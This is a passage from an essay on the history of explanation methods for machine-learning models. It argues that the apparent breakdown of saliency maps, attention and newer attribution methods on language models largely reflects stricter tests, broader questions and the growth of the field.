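Testing a method numerically from the start doesn't prevent this. Chaszczewicz describes the same sequence for saliency maps, attention and explanations of graph networks, which process data such as molecules or social networks. Developers demonstrate a method in a simple setting, someone devises a harder test that exposes its limits, and further tests give conflicting results. GNNExplainer, a 2019 method for graph networks, was tested numerically from the start. Its developers planted small patterns in artificial graphs and checked whether the method found them.

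### Old methods, new methods and the same tests

If stricter tests explain the apparent breakdown, older methods should fail those tests on older models too, and they largely do. The randomization tests, ROAR and the 2022 shortcut study all used ordinary image classifiers and found faults in methods available by 2017. The tests needed no new technology, since anyone with a trained network in 2013 could have randomized its weights. However, the gradient and GradCAM passed the randomization tests, and some of the tests had faults of their own.

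Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that the researcher Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work from saliency methods, which faced growing scepticism. So researchers were already losing confidence in saliency maps of image classifiers more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

The same account also implies that newer methods should do no worse than older ones under the same test. Results for newer attribution methods mostly agree. ContextCite matched or beat older methods on Llama, and SPEX predicted the effects of masking better than LIME did.

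Stricter standards can't fully explain the poor results of self-explanations. In the entity-resolution study, the language models' own importance scores did worse than older post-hoc methods on the same deletion test, although the test favoured the post-hoc methods.

The evidence on sparse autoencoders is less direct. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite findings that explanations based on these autoencoders did worse than simpler baselines at steering a model's behaviour. Those baselines aren't necessarily older explanation methods, and a method that steers poorly might still describe the model well.

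Even if both predictions held everywhere, the old methods could still fail more badly on a chatbot than on a classifier. The studies described here do not settle whether they do.

### A new field with familiar arguments

A split among researchers may partly explain why the failures seem new. Olah's project began with image classifiers, for which interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. When it turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had been analysing their neurons, attention and internal representations for about five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, often because they thought language models might threaten humanity's survival. The newcomers mostly shared their findings on blogs and forums, and many established researchers did not know their community existed.

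The newer community then went through many of the same arguments. By 2018, critics had noticed that some probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and critics later raised a similar objection to sparse autoencoders. Researchers had also learned that finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it, so both probes and autoencoders need experiments that intervene on the model. Mechanistic researchers have returned to gradient-based attribution, although Olah had chosen the new name partly to distance his work from it.

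Wiegreffe took part in the dispute over attention, so this history comes from the older community's side. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, also traces the field to earlier research and compares the debate about attention to the one about saliency maps. But Saphra co-wrote it, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A researcher who doesn't know the older tests may mistake an old failure in a new method for a new problem. This could make methods seem to be getting worse when their quality hasn't changed.

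### Bigger questions

A saliency map gives only narrow information about one input. Someone deciding whether to release a chatbot wants to know how it will behave in future conversations, which no collection of saliency maps can establish. Doshi-Velez and Kim already distinguished *local* interpretability, which concerns a specific decision, from *global* interpretability, which concerns a model's general patterns.

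The bigger questions are old too. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim gave safety and discrimination as reasons for wanting explanations, and noted that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. They wrote that one person might want to check how a self-driving car handles particular scenarios, while another might want to check that it drives safely in cities in general. Lipton discussed the European Union's proposed right to explanation in 2016. He thought such explanations would have to let people contest a decision, an idea that published research hardly addressed.

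Safety has since become a more prominent motive. Barez, Wu and colleagues organize their 2026 survey around whether understanding models makes them safer. They say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

Guo, Wu and Yiu concluded that explanations of language models fall short of current financial rules. But some legal duties still call for local explanations. A lender that has to tell a customer why it refused credit must explain that single decision, whether it used a language model or a simple scoring formula. The shortfall also doesn't show that regulators have become more demanding. Showing that would require comparing their current rules for language models with what they previously required of other credit models.

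The practitioners' aims show little sign of a change. Only three of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey named regulatory compliance as a goal. More than half wanted to understand patterns in data, to increase trust or to debug a model, and the first two aims are close to ones Lipton described in 2016. The sample is too small to represent the field, and it may include few people who work under strict regulation.

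Stricter standards therefore explain some complaints, and bigger questions explain others. If a heat map stays the same when someone randomizes the model, the method has a defect that a stricter test exposed. But a heat map may still explain one output well even if it doesn't show whether a chatbot is honest. It could not have proved that an image classifier was safe either.

### More tests, more reported failures

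The number of published failures would have grown even if methods, standards and demands had all stayed the same, because the field grew. Nauta and colleagues found only five relevant papers from 2014 and three from 2015 at the twelve conferences they covered, while Moshkovitz and colleagues found 617 at three conferences in 2023 and 2024. If one evaluation in ten found a serious failure, 20 evaluations would produce two such findings and 600 would produce 60.

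The later record is probably also too harsh, because critics needed only one counterexample to report a failure. The early record is biased the other way, because developers could choose which examples to show in their own papers. Of the 361 papers in Nauta and colleagues' full analysis, only 49 applied or evaluated explanation methods without introducing a new one, and the number of such papers rose substantially only in 2019 and 2020. Before then, most of the evidence about a method at these conferences came from papers introducing new methods, so the lack of reported failures is weak evidence that the methods worked.
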